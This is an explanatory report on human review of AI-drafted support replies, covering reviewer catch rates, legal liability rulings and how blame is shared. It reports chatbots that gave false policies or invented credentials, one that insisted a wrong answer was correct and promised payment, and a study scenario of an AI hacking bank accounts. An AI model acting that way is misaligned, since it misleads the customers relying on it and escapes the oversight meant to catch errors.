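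The answer goes to a supervisor, who can edit it before approving or rejecting it. *Introducing Caddy*, the developers' description of Caddy, says that the adviser sees only approved answers. If the supervisor rejects an answer, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments instead. The adviser explains an approved answer to the client in her own words, which gives a second person the chance to notice a problem.

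Citizens Advice tested Caddy in six local offices. *Caddy*, a page from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a randomised trial in which 80% of responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. Advisers received supervisor-approved answers in about four minutes, and the Stanford article says answers had previously taken ten. The results cover more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as those without it to say they felt confident in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

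Caddy's 80% is an approval rate, though the Stanford article treats it as accuracy. Supervisors would have approved 80% of the answers if 20% were wrong and they caught every error. They would also have approved 80% if 30% were wrong and they caught two-thirds of the errors, but then one in eight approved answers would have been wrong. A supervisor who approved everything would have had an approval rate of 100%. The advisers' confidence doesn't establish Caddy's accuracy either, since caseworkers in Los Angeles did not know how accurate their chatbot was.

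None of these accounts reports what share of errors the supervisors caught. That matters because Citizens Advice was considering reducing their role. Some advisers found the wait for approval frustrating, so the team was looking at letting experienced advisers approve low-risk answers themselves. It also hoped to build a bank of fully accurate answers that advisers could use without review. A planted-error test would show whether experienced advisers catch as many errors as supervisors do, and whether supervisors catch enough.

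### Workload and rewards

Giving workers fewer chats at once might improve review by leaving them more time to check, but research on time pressure doesn't clearly support this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes the evidence as ambiguous and suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

A company could test this fairly cheaply by randomly limiting some workers to two open chats and others to three, planting the same errors in both groups' drafts, and comparing the catch rates. With 50 planted drafts in each group, the test could detect only a large difference, so it would have to run long enough to include more.

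Changing what workers are paid for seems more promising, because workers paid by the piece lose money whenever they check a draft carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things, but none of the studies described here tested different pay schemes for people who review drafts. If a company pays for each edit, workers will make trivial changes, such as rewording greetings, and if it pays for each planted error they catch, they may reject correct drafts too. A fairer score would count both the wrong drafts a team stops and the correct ones it leaves alone, over enough drafts to be reliable.

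Paying workers for quality is also easier to defend when they can see why a draft was wrong. Becker and colleagues think immediate feedback helped partly because it motivated people, and they mention that baggage screeners found the planted threats made a monotonous job more engaging.

### The cost of slowing people down

Every check these remedies add takes up time the drafts were supposed to save, and people dislike the extra checks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the measures that best reduced overreliance were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. Workers who find a check annoying may click through it or stop using the tool.

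The objection holds for checks on every draft. In the study of eye doctors in India, a draft saved an average of 24 seconds per answer, so a 24-second check on each one would have cancelled the saving. A check of the same length on one draft in five would add less than five seconds per answer on average.

A company can compare the time spent on review with the errors it prevents. Suppose 2% of 10,000 drafts are wrong, and a ten-second check on every draft raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%. The checks take nearly 28 hours and stop 40 more wrong messages, or about 42 minutes of work for each. If the company could identify a fifth of drafts that contained half the errors, checking only those would take 5.6 hours and stop 20 more, at about 17 minutes each. That time is well spent if a wrong message could cost a customer the price of a laptop, but not if it only gets the shop's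 opening hours slightly wrong.

Some of the time saved by approving drafts quickly is lost later. A worker who approves the 30-day draft in three seconds saves the shop a minute, but the shop spends much longer on the dispute when the customer returns the laptop. Drafts can also improve accuracy. The Los Angeles caseworkers took about as long per question with suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds), but their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points.

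### What software can check instead

Automatic checks avoid much of this friction because they can examine every draft without taking up the worker's time. They work best when the rule is simple enough to put into a table. If the shop stores its return periods by product category, software can compare the draft with the table and block "30 days" for an opened laptop, provided the table is up to date and the order record shows that the box is open. Carter recommends building refund limits into the software in the same way, so that it holds any refund above a set amount until someone with the right authority approves it.

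Companies increasingly use a second language model to look for the many errors that don't fit in a table. Neither models nor people are clearly better at this. Airbnb's AI checker did better than human reviewers at checking records of promises, but Stanford's AI checker often disagreed with a physician. If a model checks a draft against the same outdated page that the first model used to write it, it will probably approve the mistake. A person can call the warehouse or ask the customer whether he has opened the box.

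False alarms also limit what an automatic checker can do. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong drafts and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 2% of 10,000 drafts are wrong, it flags 160 wrong drafts and 490 correct ones, so about three out of four warnings are false. *Who Does What?* mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who start to ignore warnings when they see too many. Unflagged drafts are also a risk, because a support worker may assume they are safe, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done with unmarked images.

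The software can avoid this by withholding or rewriting the drafts it rejects and showing the others without comment, so that the worker never sees a sign that a draft has passed. But she will then see fewer errors and may become less likely to notice those that remain, as with a better model.

GOV.UK Chat is a British government assistant that answers questions from the guidance on the government's website. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that subject experts and automated tools assess its answers together, and that accuracy has risen from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. A support company could similarly have software check every draft and experts audit a sample, including some drafts that the software passed. It should also test the software with its planted errors, so that it knows the catch rates of both the software and the people who rely on it.

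## Who is liable to the customer for a wrong answer?

A company is usually liable for a wrong answer given in its name, whether a support worker wrote it, approved it or never saw it. The customer therefore rarely has to prove who wrote it. Authorship can still matter when the customer has to show that somebody was careless, and the kind of claim largely determines how much the customer gets. None of the rulings on AI statements described here involved a draft that a person had approved, so conclusions about blended conversations have to be based on similar cases.

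### Contract, carelessness and consumer law

If the electronics shop made the laptop's owner a binding promise, the shop has to keep it, however careful its staff were. Whether the promise is binding is less clear, because he had already bought the laptop when he asked. English law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return. "Send it back within 30 days and we'll refund you" may well qualify, since he gives up the laptop. "Our returns period is 30 days" sounds more like a mistaken description of the existing contract, and a mistaken description doesn't usually change the contract.

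A support worker's promise about returns can bind the shop even if the worker had no authority to change its returns policy. Under a rule lawyers call apparent authority, this happens when the shop's own conduct gave the customer good reason to think the worker could speak for it on returns. A shop that directs questions about returns to its support chat has probably given the customer such a reason. The rule wouldn't help a customer if a worker had promised them a second laptop for free. The rule also developed for people, so when an AI agent makes the promise, a court might instead treat the message as the shop's own.

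A customer who has no binding promise to enforce can still claim for negligent misrepresentation if he lost money by reasonably relying on a careless false statement. Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for a legal wrong that a worker commits in the course of her job, even if its managers did nothing wrong.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce addressed both kinds of claim in its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce concluded that a company can't be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool isn't a person, but can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses one. The statement isn't law, though Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) notes that English judges have adopted earlier ones.

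Regulators and consumer groups can enforce consumer law without waiting for a customer to sue. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or provides it. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

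In the EU, a false statement to a single consumer can be a misleading commercial practice, even if the company didn't intend it and the customer could have found the right information elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held this in a 2015 case involving the Hungarian cable company UPC, which had given one customer the wrong date for the end of his billing period.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a support chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel.

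Moffatt also spoke to a human employee that day. The employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying for it later. Moffatt booked full-price flights and applied within the 90 days. In the months of emails that followed, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

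The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. Finally, Air Canada relied on its contract with passengers but didn't supply the relevant terms, so this defence failed for lack of evidence.

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all five. He calculated that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48 and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to 812.02 Canadian dollars.

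*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is a weak precedent. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal academics, called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis.

The finding of negligence is the least supported part of the decision. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and Rivers didn't identify any careless step in building or testing it. Most of his reasoning explains why Moffatt was entitled to believe the answer, which is a separate question from whether Air Canada was careless. A company that produced its contract and test records might give a court more evidence to weigh, but it would still have trouble arguing that its own chatbot was a separate party.

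### A chatbot that invented medical specialists

In a 2026 ruling, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, dealt with that argument more thoroughly. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When someone asked the website's chatbot about their qualifications, it said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist in Germany. Both men are doctors, but neither had completed any specialist training.

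Aesthetify said that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside supplier had built it and trained it only on the company's own texts, which contained no false claims about the two men. The court nevertheless held that the answers were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct, because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over how it communicated. After the association complained, Aesthetify had quickly stopped the false answers by changing the chatbot's instructions and adding a filter for the German word for a specialist doctor. The judges treated this as proof of control.

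The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if it had been liable only for failing to take precautions. Patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, the company could easily have prevented the error, and healthcare businesses must meet especially strict standards. The court left open whether a company is also liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

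On 12 May 2026 the court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 towards the association's costs. The association didn't need to find a patient who had lost money, because it was asking for an injunction. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as consistent with Moffatt. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026, since the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

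### Google's AI Overviews

Two weeks after the Hamm ruling, a regional court in Munich reached a similar conclusion about search summaries. Someone had searched Google for a publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested adding. The AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results, answered "yes" and described dubious practices, confusing the publisher with other companies.

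The court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the injunction that the publisher and a related company wanted. It held that the Overview was Google's own statement because the Overview answered in its own words and structure. The Overview also linked the publisher to companies that none of the cited pages connected with it. Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, so it couldn't use the legal protections for those who only host or list other people's content.

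Google argued that users could check the sources and knew that they shouldn't blindly trust AI. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't usually excuse the person who makes it. They suggested that a duty to check an Overview might begin only when someone complains, but the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't compared the Overview with its sources. In mid-June, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

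The differences between a support reply and a search summary mostly weaken the company's position. Google was summarising strangers' websites for anyone who searched, whereas the electronics shop is telling a customer about its own policy and his own order, and already has the right answer somewhere. But the Munich claimants were companies protecting their reputations, and neither had acted on the false answer. The ruling therefore helps the laptop's owner show that the AI agent's message was the shop's statement, but does not help him claim compensation.

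In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) reports on two German rulings from September 2025. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a company can be liable for AI Overviews under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. Vetrugno sees the cases as converging even though they rest on different statutes. That seems right for Germany, but most of these rulings come from lower courts, and the Federal Court of Justice could still rule differently.

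### A promise that didn't bind

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case about a general-purpose chatbot. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes how a Mr Liang asked the chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot replied that the information was correct, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

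The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The court held that the chatbot was not the provider's representative and that Liang couldn't reasonably treat its promise as the provider's commitment. Wrong information alone didn't make the provider liable either. The provider had used standard methods to improve accuracy and displayed prominent warnings, and Liang hadn't shown actual loss.

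This is little comfort to a shop. The court stressed that a general chatbot faces unpredictable questions on every subject, so its provider can't check every answer. A support AI agent answers a much narrower range of questions, and the shop invites customers to rely on what it says about returns. The court also based its finding about the promise on the circumstances of the case, so even a Chinese court might treat a promise from a shop's own AI agent differently.

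### Three ways to get the laptop answer wrong

The laptop's owner could receive the false 30-day answer in three ways. An AI agent could send it directly, a worker could send a wrong draft unedited, or a worker could delete a correct draft and type the wrong period herself. The comparison below follows English law as the taskforce describes it. Parts of the comparison are inference because no court has decided such a case.

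| | AI agent sent it | Worker sent a wrong draft unedited | Worker replaced a correct draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose statement it is | Almost certainly the shop's | The shop's | The shop's |
| Where the carelessness might lie | Old documents, poor testing, weak supervision | The same causes, her review, or the time she had for it | Her own mistake, her training or her access to the policy |
| Vicarious liability | Not for the software, but possibly for a careless supervisor | Possible | Possible |
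| Was it reasonable to rely on the answer? | Probably, though a clear warning could weaken the claim | Yes, since it appeared to come from a person | Yes, for the same reason |

When the AI agent sends the answer, there may be no careless employee to blame. Slaughter and May report that the taskforce would look for carelessness in the decisions that allowed the false output, such as those about design, testing and deployment. The shop could defend itself with records showing that it tested the AI agent on returns questions and removed old policy pages. Records showing that the agent was working from a three-year-old page would help the customer instead. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* adds that liability for an autonomous system depends partly on how closely somebody supervised it or should have supervised it.

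When a worker approves the draft, the shop can cite that review as a safeguard, but the customer can ask whether it worked. A shop that had planted errors and found that its workers caught only 40% of them would have to explain what it did next. A shop that had never tested its reviewers would have little to show except a policy telling them to be careful. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a business is more likely to be liable if it adopts AI output as its own or publishes it without adequate oversight. A shop can do both by sending a draft unedited.

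Approval also makes it harder for the shop to deny responsibility for the text. The taskforce thinks that someone who merely passes on information as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. A worker who sends a draft under her own name isn't merely passing on AI output. If the shop had told workers to approve drafts without reading them, a customer might try to argue deceit, which in English law can include making a false statement without caring whether it is true, but an ordinary lapse of attention wouldn't meet that standard.

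When the worker replaces a correct draft with a wrong answer, the log shows that the right answer was on her screen. That makes carelessness easier to prove, although she might have had a sensible reason to distrust the draft. The AI did not cause this error, so the shop is liable much as it would have been without the software.

The customer could also sue the worker, but he would rarely have reason to. The shop has more money, and English courts are reluctant to make an employee personally liable for a careless statement when she spoke only for her employer. The shop owes the customer the same amount whether or not it can recover its losses from her or from the software supplier.

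Who wrote the answer matters much less in contract or consumer law. A shop must keep a binding promise no matter how it came to make it, and the Hamm court ordered Aesthetify to stop without having to find anyone at fault.

### How much the customer can recover

The customer may be in the right and still recover very little. Suppose the laptop cost £900, would now sell second-hand for £700, and costs £20 to post. If the 30-day answer was a binding promise, he returns the laptop to the shop and gets £900.

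He would recover far less for negligent misrepresentation, where damages aim to put him where he would have been if nobody had told him anything false. A correct answer would have left him with an opened laptop and no refund, so his loss is the £20 postage, plus whatever it costs to get the laptop back. He could claim more if the answer made him miss another opportunity. For example, if he turned down a friend's offer of £750 because he expected a refund, he has lost another £50, but he would need evidence of the offer.

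The result changes if he asked before buying and wouldn't have bought the laptop without the 30-day return period. He paid £900 for something now worth £700, so he could claim roughly £200 plus postage. He may also be able to cancel the purchase under English law and recover the whole price. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the shop has to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe its statement, which could be hard if an AI agent wrote the answer and nobody at the shop had read it.

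Moffatt received as much as if Air Canada had kept the chatbot's promise, even though the claim was for misrepresentation. The Civil Resolution Tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price, and it used the reduced fare as the flights' market value. The laptop's owner can't make the same argument about his purchase because he had made it 20 days earlier.

When the shop wrongly denies a refund, the customer still has his right to it under the contract or consumer law. But he has to discover the mistake before the time limit for using that right runs out.

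Few people will sue over £20. Regulators and consumer associations are therefore important, because they can act on a pattern of small errors, or on one error that reveals a wider problem.

### How much a warning helps

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, advise businesses to warn users that a chatbot's output may be wrong. A warning could help the shop argue that the customer shouldn't have relied on the answer, and warnings counted in the Chinese provider's favour. But courts seem unlikely to let a company use a small-print warning to avoid responsibility for answers about its own rules.

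The Hamm judges rejected the claim that consumers know they have to check what a chatbot tells them. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and observed that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. In Moffatt, the airline was liable even though the reply itself linked to the correct policy. None of these cases involved a prominent warning beside a support reply, though, and the Munich court noted that the Overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable.

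A specific warning probably works better than a general one. A customer who reads "Please don't send the laptop back until we confirm that it qualifies" knows what to do and could avoid the loss. A general notice such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't tell him which part is wrong. It would also look odd under a message from a named worker, who is supposed to have checked it already.

The shop can't simply exclude all liability in its terms, either, because unfair terms in consumer contracts don't bind the consumer in the UK or the EU. Courts can reduce compensation when the claimant was partly to blame, for instance by ignoring an obvious contradiction. But Enyo Law reports that the taskforce thinks a reduction is less likely for a private individual than for a business.

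### Clinicians and other professionals

A physician who sends an AI draft owes the patient a duty of care independent of her employer's. The taskforce suggests professionals can be negligent if they use an unsuitable model, use AI inappropriately or fail to check its output. Suppose a physician approves the draft that gives general stomach advice to a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, and the delay injures the child. She can't defend herself just by saying the AI left out the warning, because recognising that the child needs urgent care is her job.

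She might point out that most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed the same error. That could show that the error is easy to miss, but it probably wouldn't excuse her. Courts ask what a reasonably competent physician would do, and a common mistake can still fall below that standard.

The taskforce suggests that professionals could also be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it. By the same reasoning, a physician who deletes a correct warning from an AI draft may have to explain why. Rejecting every draft therefore isn't automatically the safe choice, though she doesn't have to accept whatever the model writes.

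Disclaimers offer less protection here too. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* argues that it would be odd for a general disclaimer to eliminate the duty of a person who gives detailed legal or medical advice for a fee, and asks how far the same reasoning should apply to chatbots. A hospital that puts "AI-generated" at the bottom of a physician's message therefore shouldn't expect the label to remove the physician's responsibility or its own.

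### Product liability

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The EU's revised directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the directive applies only to products that reach the market after that date.

The directive won't help the laptop's owner because it doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as a refused refund or wasted postage. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It also applies mainly to manufacturers, so a shop that only uses a drafting tool wouldn't normally be liable under it.

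A patient's injury is more likely to fall within it. If defective drafting software contributed to a delay in a child's treatment, the family might be able to claim from the supplier. The supplier couldn't reduce what it owed them merely because a physician had also missed the error. The family would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although courts can presume either in some difficult cases.

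They would also have to deal with the directive's distinction between software, which is a product, and information, which isn't. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. A supplier could argue that a wrong reply is merely information, while the family could argue that software designed to draft medical replies is defective if it leaves out urgent warnings. It isn't yet clear which argument a court would accept.

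The directive doesn't bind the UK. Slaughter and May think strict product liability in the UK is probably relevant only when AI is part of a physical product, such as a household appliance. The Law Commission is reviewing the rules, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). For now, a British patient harmed by a wrong AI-drafted reply would usually have to show that the clinician, the hospital or the supplier was careless.

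## How is blame shared between the company, the worker and the software supplier?

The electronics shop may owe the laptop's owner compensation whoever wrote the 30-day reply, but who deserves the blame is a separate question. A manager looking into the complaint will probably start with the worker whose name is on the message, but someone else bought the drafting tool and decided how many chats she should handle at once. The software supplier also played a part, though its contract with the shop probably leaves it with little to pay.

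### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can get the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The argument concerns how people assign blame, not legal liability.

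One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had stuck open, the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks. The operators made a bad decision partly because their instrument readings were misleading.

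Under American aviation certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take control in an emergency. If the handover itself leads to a crash, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. A supplier of drafting software can create much the same situation by warning that drafts may be wrong and telling the company to review them. A wrong draft then counts as normal, and only the worker who sends it has done anything wrong.

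The comparison fits support work fairly well. A support worker may decide on a draft within seconds, as on Taobao, and sometimes can't open the article it is based on. She also controls neither the search nor the documents. But a pilot in a stalling aircraft can't pause, whereas a draft isn't sent until the support worker clicks. Elish also expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after highly publicised accidents. A wrong returns deadline is unlikely to make the news, but a manager who finds only the worker's name in the log may blame her just as quickly.

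Someone supervising an AI agent is closer to the safety driver of the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so she may share some of the blame. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that rarely needs help and take over at the last second, a job people are known to do badly.

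Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed in commands too quickly. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't have seen the malfunction, and that by the time the press reported it, months of investigation had already traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Support companies could likewise find out what happened before they assign blame.

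### How review can protect the people who bought the system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies require. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the frontline staff who use it. Some of the documents also cover private organisations, so Green thinks much of the analysis applies outside government.

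Austria's public employment service has promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but has answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that a person reviews. A support company could likewise credit its AI for faster replies and blame its workers for wrong ones. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, lists "ceremonial sign-off" among the ways oversight can fail.

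Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping for AI drafts. Reviewers catch some errors, and Citizens Advice's supervisors didn't approve everything. But the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim. Even if the shop's workers caught most wrong drafts, its managers would still have to answer for buying the tool and deciding how much time to allow for checking.

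Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then obtain public approval. A private shop has no equivalent of public approval, but it could do the rest. The manager who wants AI drafts would plant errors in some of them, record what share the agents catch, and sign a statement that this rate is good enough. If a wrong draft later reached a customer, the shop would have a record of who accepted that risk and who clicked "send".

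### The worker did press send

A good reply to both arguments is that the worker was free to edit or dismiss the draft instead of approving it. She may also have had information the software lacked, such as that the laptop's box was open. If a company excuses everyone who relies on a tool, workers have less reason to check its output. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way.

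*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much choice people need before they feel responsible. The 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten critical situations. Each time they saw six possible actions, of which an AI system left six, four, two or one available and greyed out the rest. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they did.

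Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two or six, who felt about equally responsible. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and warn that designers might offer one just to make a person seem responsible.

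A worker who can approve, edit or dismiss a draft has more than one option, so she would probably feel responsible too. Her choice is real if she can dismiss the draft, look up the rule and answer two minutes later, but she may have little choice if three customers are waiting and the shop scores her on speed.

### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually require two things before they hold someone morally responsible for a bad outcome. The person must have contributed to it and must have understood enough about the situation. For someone reviewing an AI's work, these requirements lead to four practical conditions:

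- **Knowledge:** she knew the reply was wrong, or could have found out from her training or the material available to her.
- **Time:** she had long enough to check it.
- **Authority:** she could correct it, hold it back or pass it to someone else.
- **No penalty:** using that authority wouldn't have cost her pay, a good rating or her job.

When one of these is missing, some of the blame should move to whoever controls it. For example, the manager who sets the number of open chats controls how much time workers have, and the company that hides source documents controls part of what they can know.

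| Arrangement | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, a person sends | Good if the current policy is on the screen, poor if the source is hidden | Often a few seconds | Yes, she can edit or dismiss | Lost earnings if she is paid by the chat |
| AI sends, a person supervises | Only if she was watching or an alert appeared | Often none before the customer reads the message | She can take over but can't unsend | Less time for her own customers |
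| AI starts, a person takes over | Depends on the transcript or summary | Some, if she reads before replying | Over her own messages only | A delay that the customer notices |
| AI translates her reply | None if she can't read the language | More time doesn't help | Yes, if she can withhold the translation | A slower reply |

Alibaba's supervisors, who were also serving other customers and were paid per chat, only partly met some of these conditions. A physician who approves a draft that misses the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis deserves more of the blame, even if the hospital gave her too little time, because patients rely on her training.

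The knowledge condition covers what the worker could have found out as well as what she knew, so not knowing the returns policy does not automatically excuse her. If the shop taught her the 14-day rule last month and she forgot it, she bears some blame, but most of the blame belongs to the shop if it relied on the drafts to teach her the policy.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Observers don't always blame the human. For *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) recruited 113 students and analysed 98 of their conversations. Each student messaged a partner by phone and tried to agree on which of nine people should get the five places in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script, either cooperating or refusing to agree. Half the students used WhatsApp, and half used Google Allo, an app that suggested AI-generated replies. Afterwards,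 the students divided responsibility for the outcome in shares totalling 100%.

| Responsibility for a failed conversation | WhatsApp | Allo, with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own share | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| The partner's share | 83.5% | 64.0% |
| The AI's share, by subtraction | Not an option | 15.8% |

A few students blamed the AI heavily, which raised its average, so Hohenstein and Jung report a trimmed mean of 7.5%, which leaves out the highest fifth and the lowest fifth of the answers. When the conversation succeeded, the AI's share was not clearly above zero. They conclude that the AI acted as a moral crumple zone, taking blame that would otherwise have fallen on the human partner, which is the reverse of what Elish describes.

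Students moved blame to the software even though the partner never used its suggested replies. This is encouraging for workers who hope customers will be lenient, but the study is weak evidence about customer support. Only 24 students in each group had a failed conversation. The two groups used different apps, and only the Allo group could name the AI, which may have prompted some students to blame it. The partner's fault was stubbornness, and a customer who has lost money on a false promise might react differently.

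Later studies point the other way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The human's teammate was either another person or an AI, and it was unclear which member had caused the problem. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human. They seem to have thought the AI had less freedom to decide.

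The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Hohenstein and Jung added an AI to a conversation between two people, and the AI received some of the blame. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human coworker with an AI, and the AI received less blame than the coworker would have. A support worker might therefore get more sympathy from a customer who knows that AI drafted the reply, but not as much as if another person had drafted it.

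Research on advice also fits this explanation. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged someone who had followed advice from a person or an AI. On average, they scored the adviser's share of responsibility at about 38 for a human and 35 for an AI. That difference is too small for a company to base a policy on.

An AI that acts alone may attract much more blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes an AI system that hacks bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. In that 2026 study, 50 participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. An AI agent that issues a wrong refund might attract blame for similar reasons. But a supervisor whose job is to watch the AI could be blamed more than a user who made an innocent request. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad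 Behavior* (2025), participants often blamed people for not understanding an AI's limits, and some blamed its developers.

Blaming the software may protect the worker, but it may also protect the company. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that when a model gets the blame, the people and institutions behind it escape attention. If the shop tells the laptop's owner that "the AI made a mistake", he may stop being angry with the worker without asking why the shop was using a three-year-old returns page.

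### Where the contracts leave the loss

Contracts between support companies and their software suppliers are much less ambiguous. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a claim, and a liability cap is the most one party has to pay the other. The comparison below uses Zendesk's *Customer Agreement* (2025) and *AI Services Addendum*, and Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) and *Additional Product Terms*. The "buyer" is the company that uses the software, such as the electronics shop.

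| | Zendesk | Intercom |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of AI output | No promise of accuracy, only that the service works materially as documented | No warranty, and a warning of possible "material inaccuracies" |
| Testing and review | Zendesk does reasonable testing, including for hallucinations; the buyer is responsible for deployment | The buyer must evaluate output before relying on it, including by human review |
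| Outside claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Outside claims the buyer covers | Those related to its data, which includes AI output under the addendum | Those related to its data, which includes AI output |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, but no cap on either side's indemnities | 12 months' fees, but no cap on the buyer's duties over its data |

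The most important clause treats AI output as the buyer's own data. If the laptop's owner sued the supplier instead of the shop, the shop would apparently have to pay for the supplier's defence and any damages, because the 30-day draft counts as the shop's data. With Zendesk, this reading relies on the addendum, which a buyer has to sign separately.

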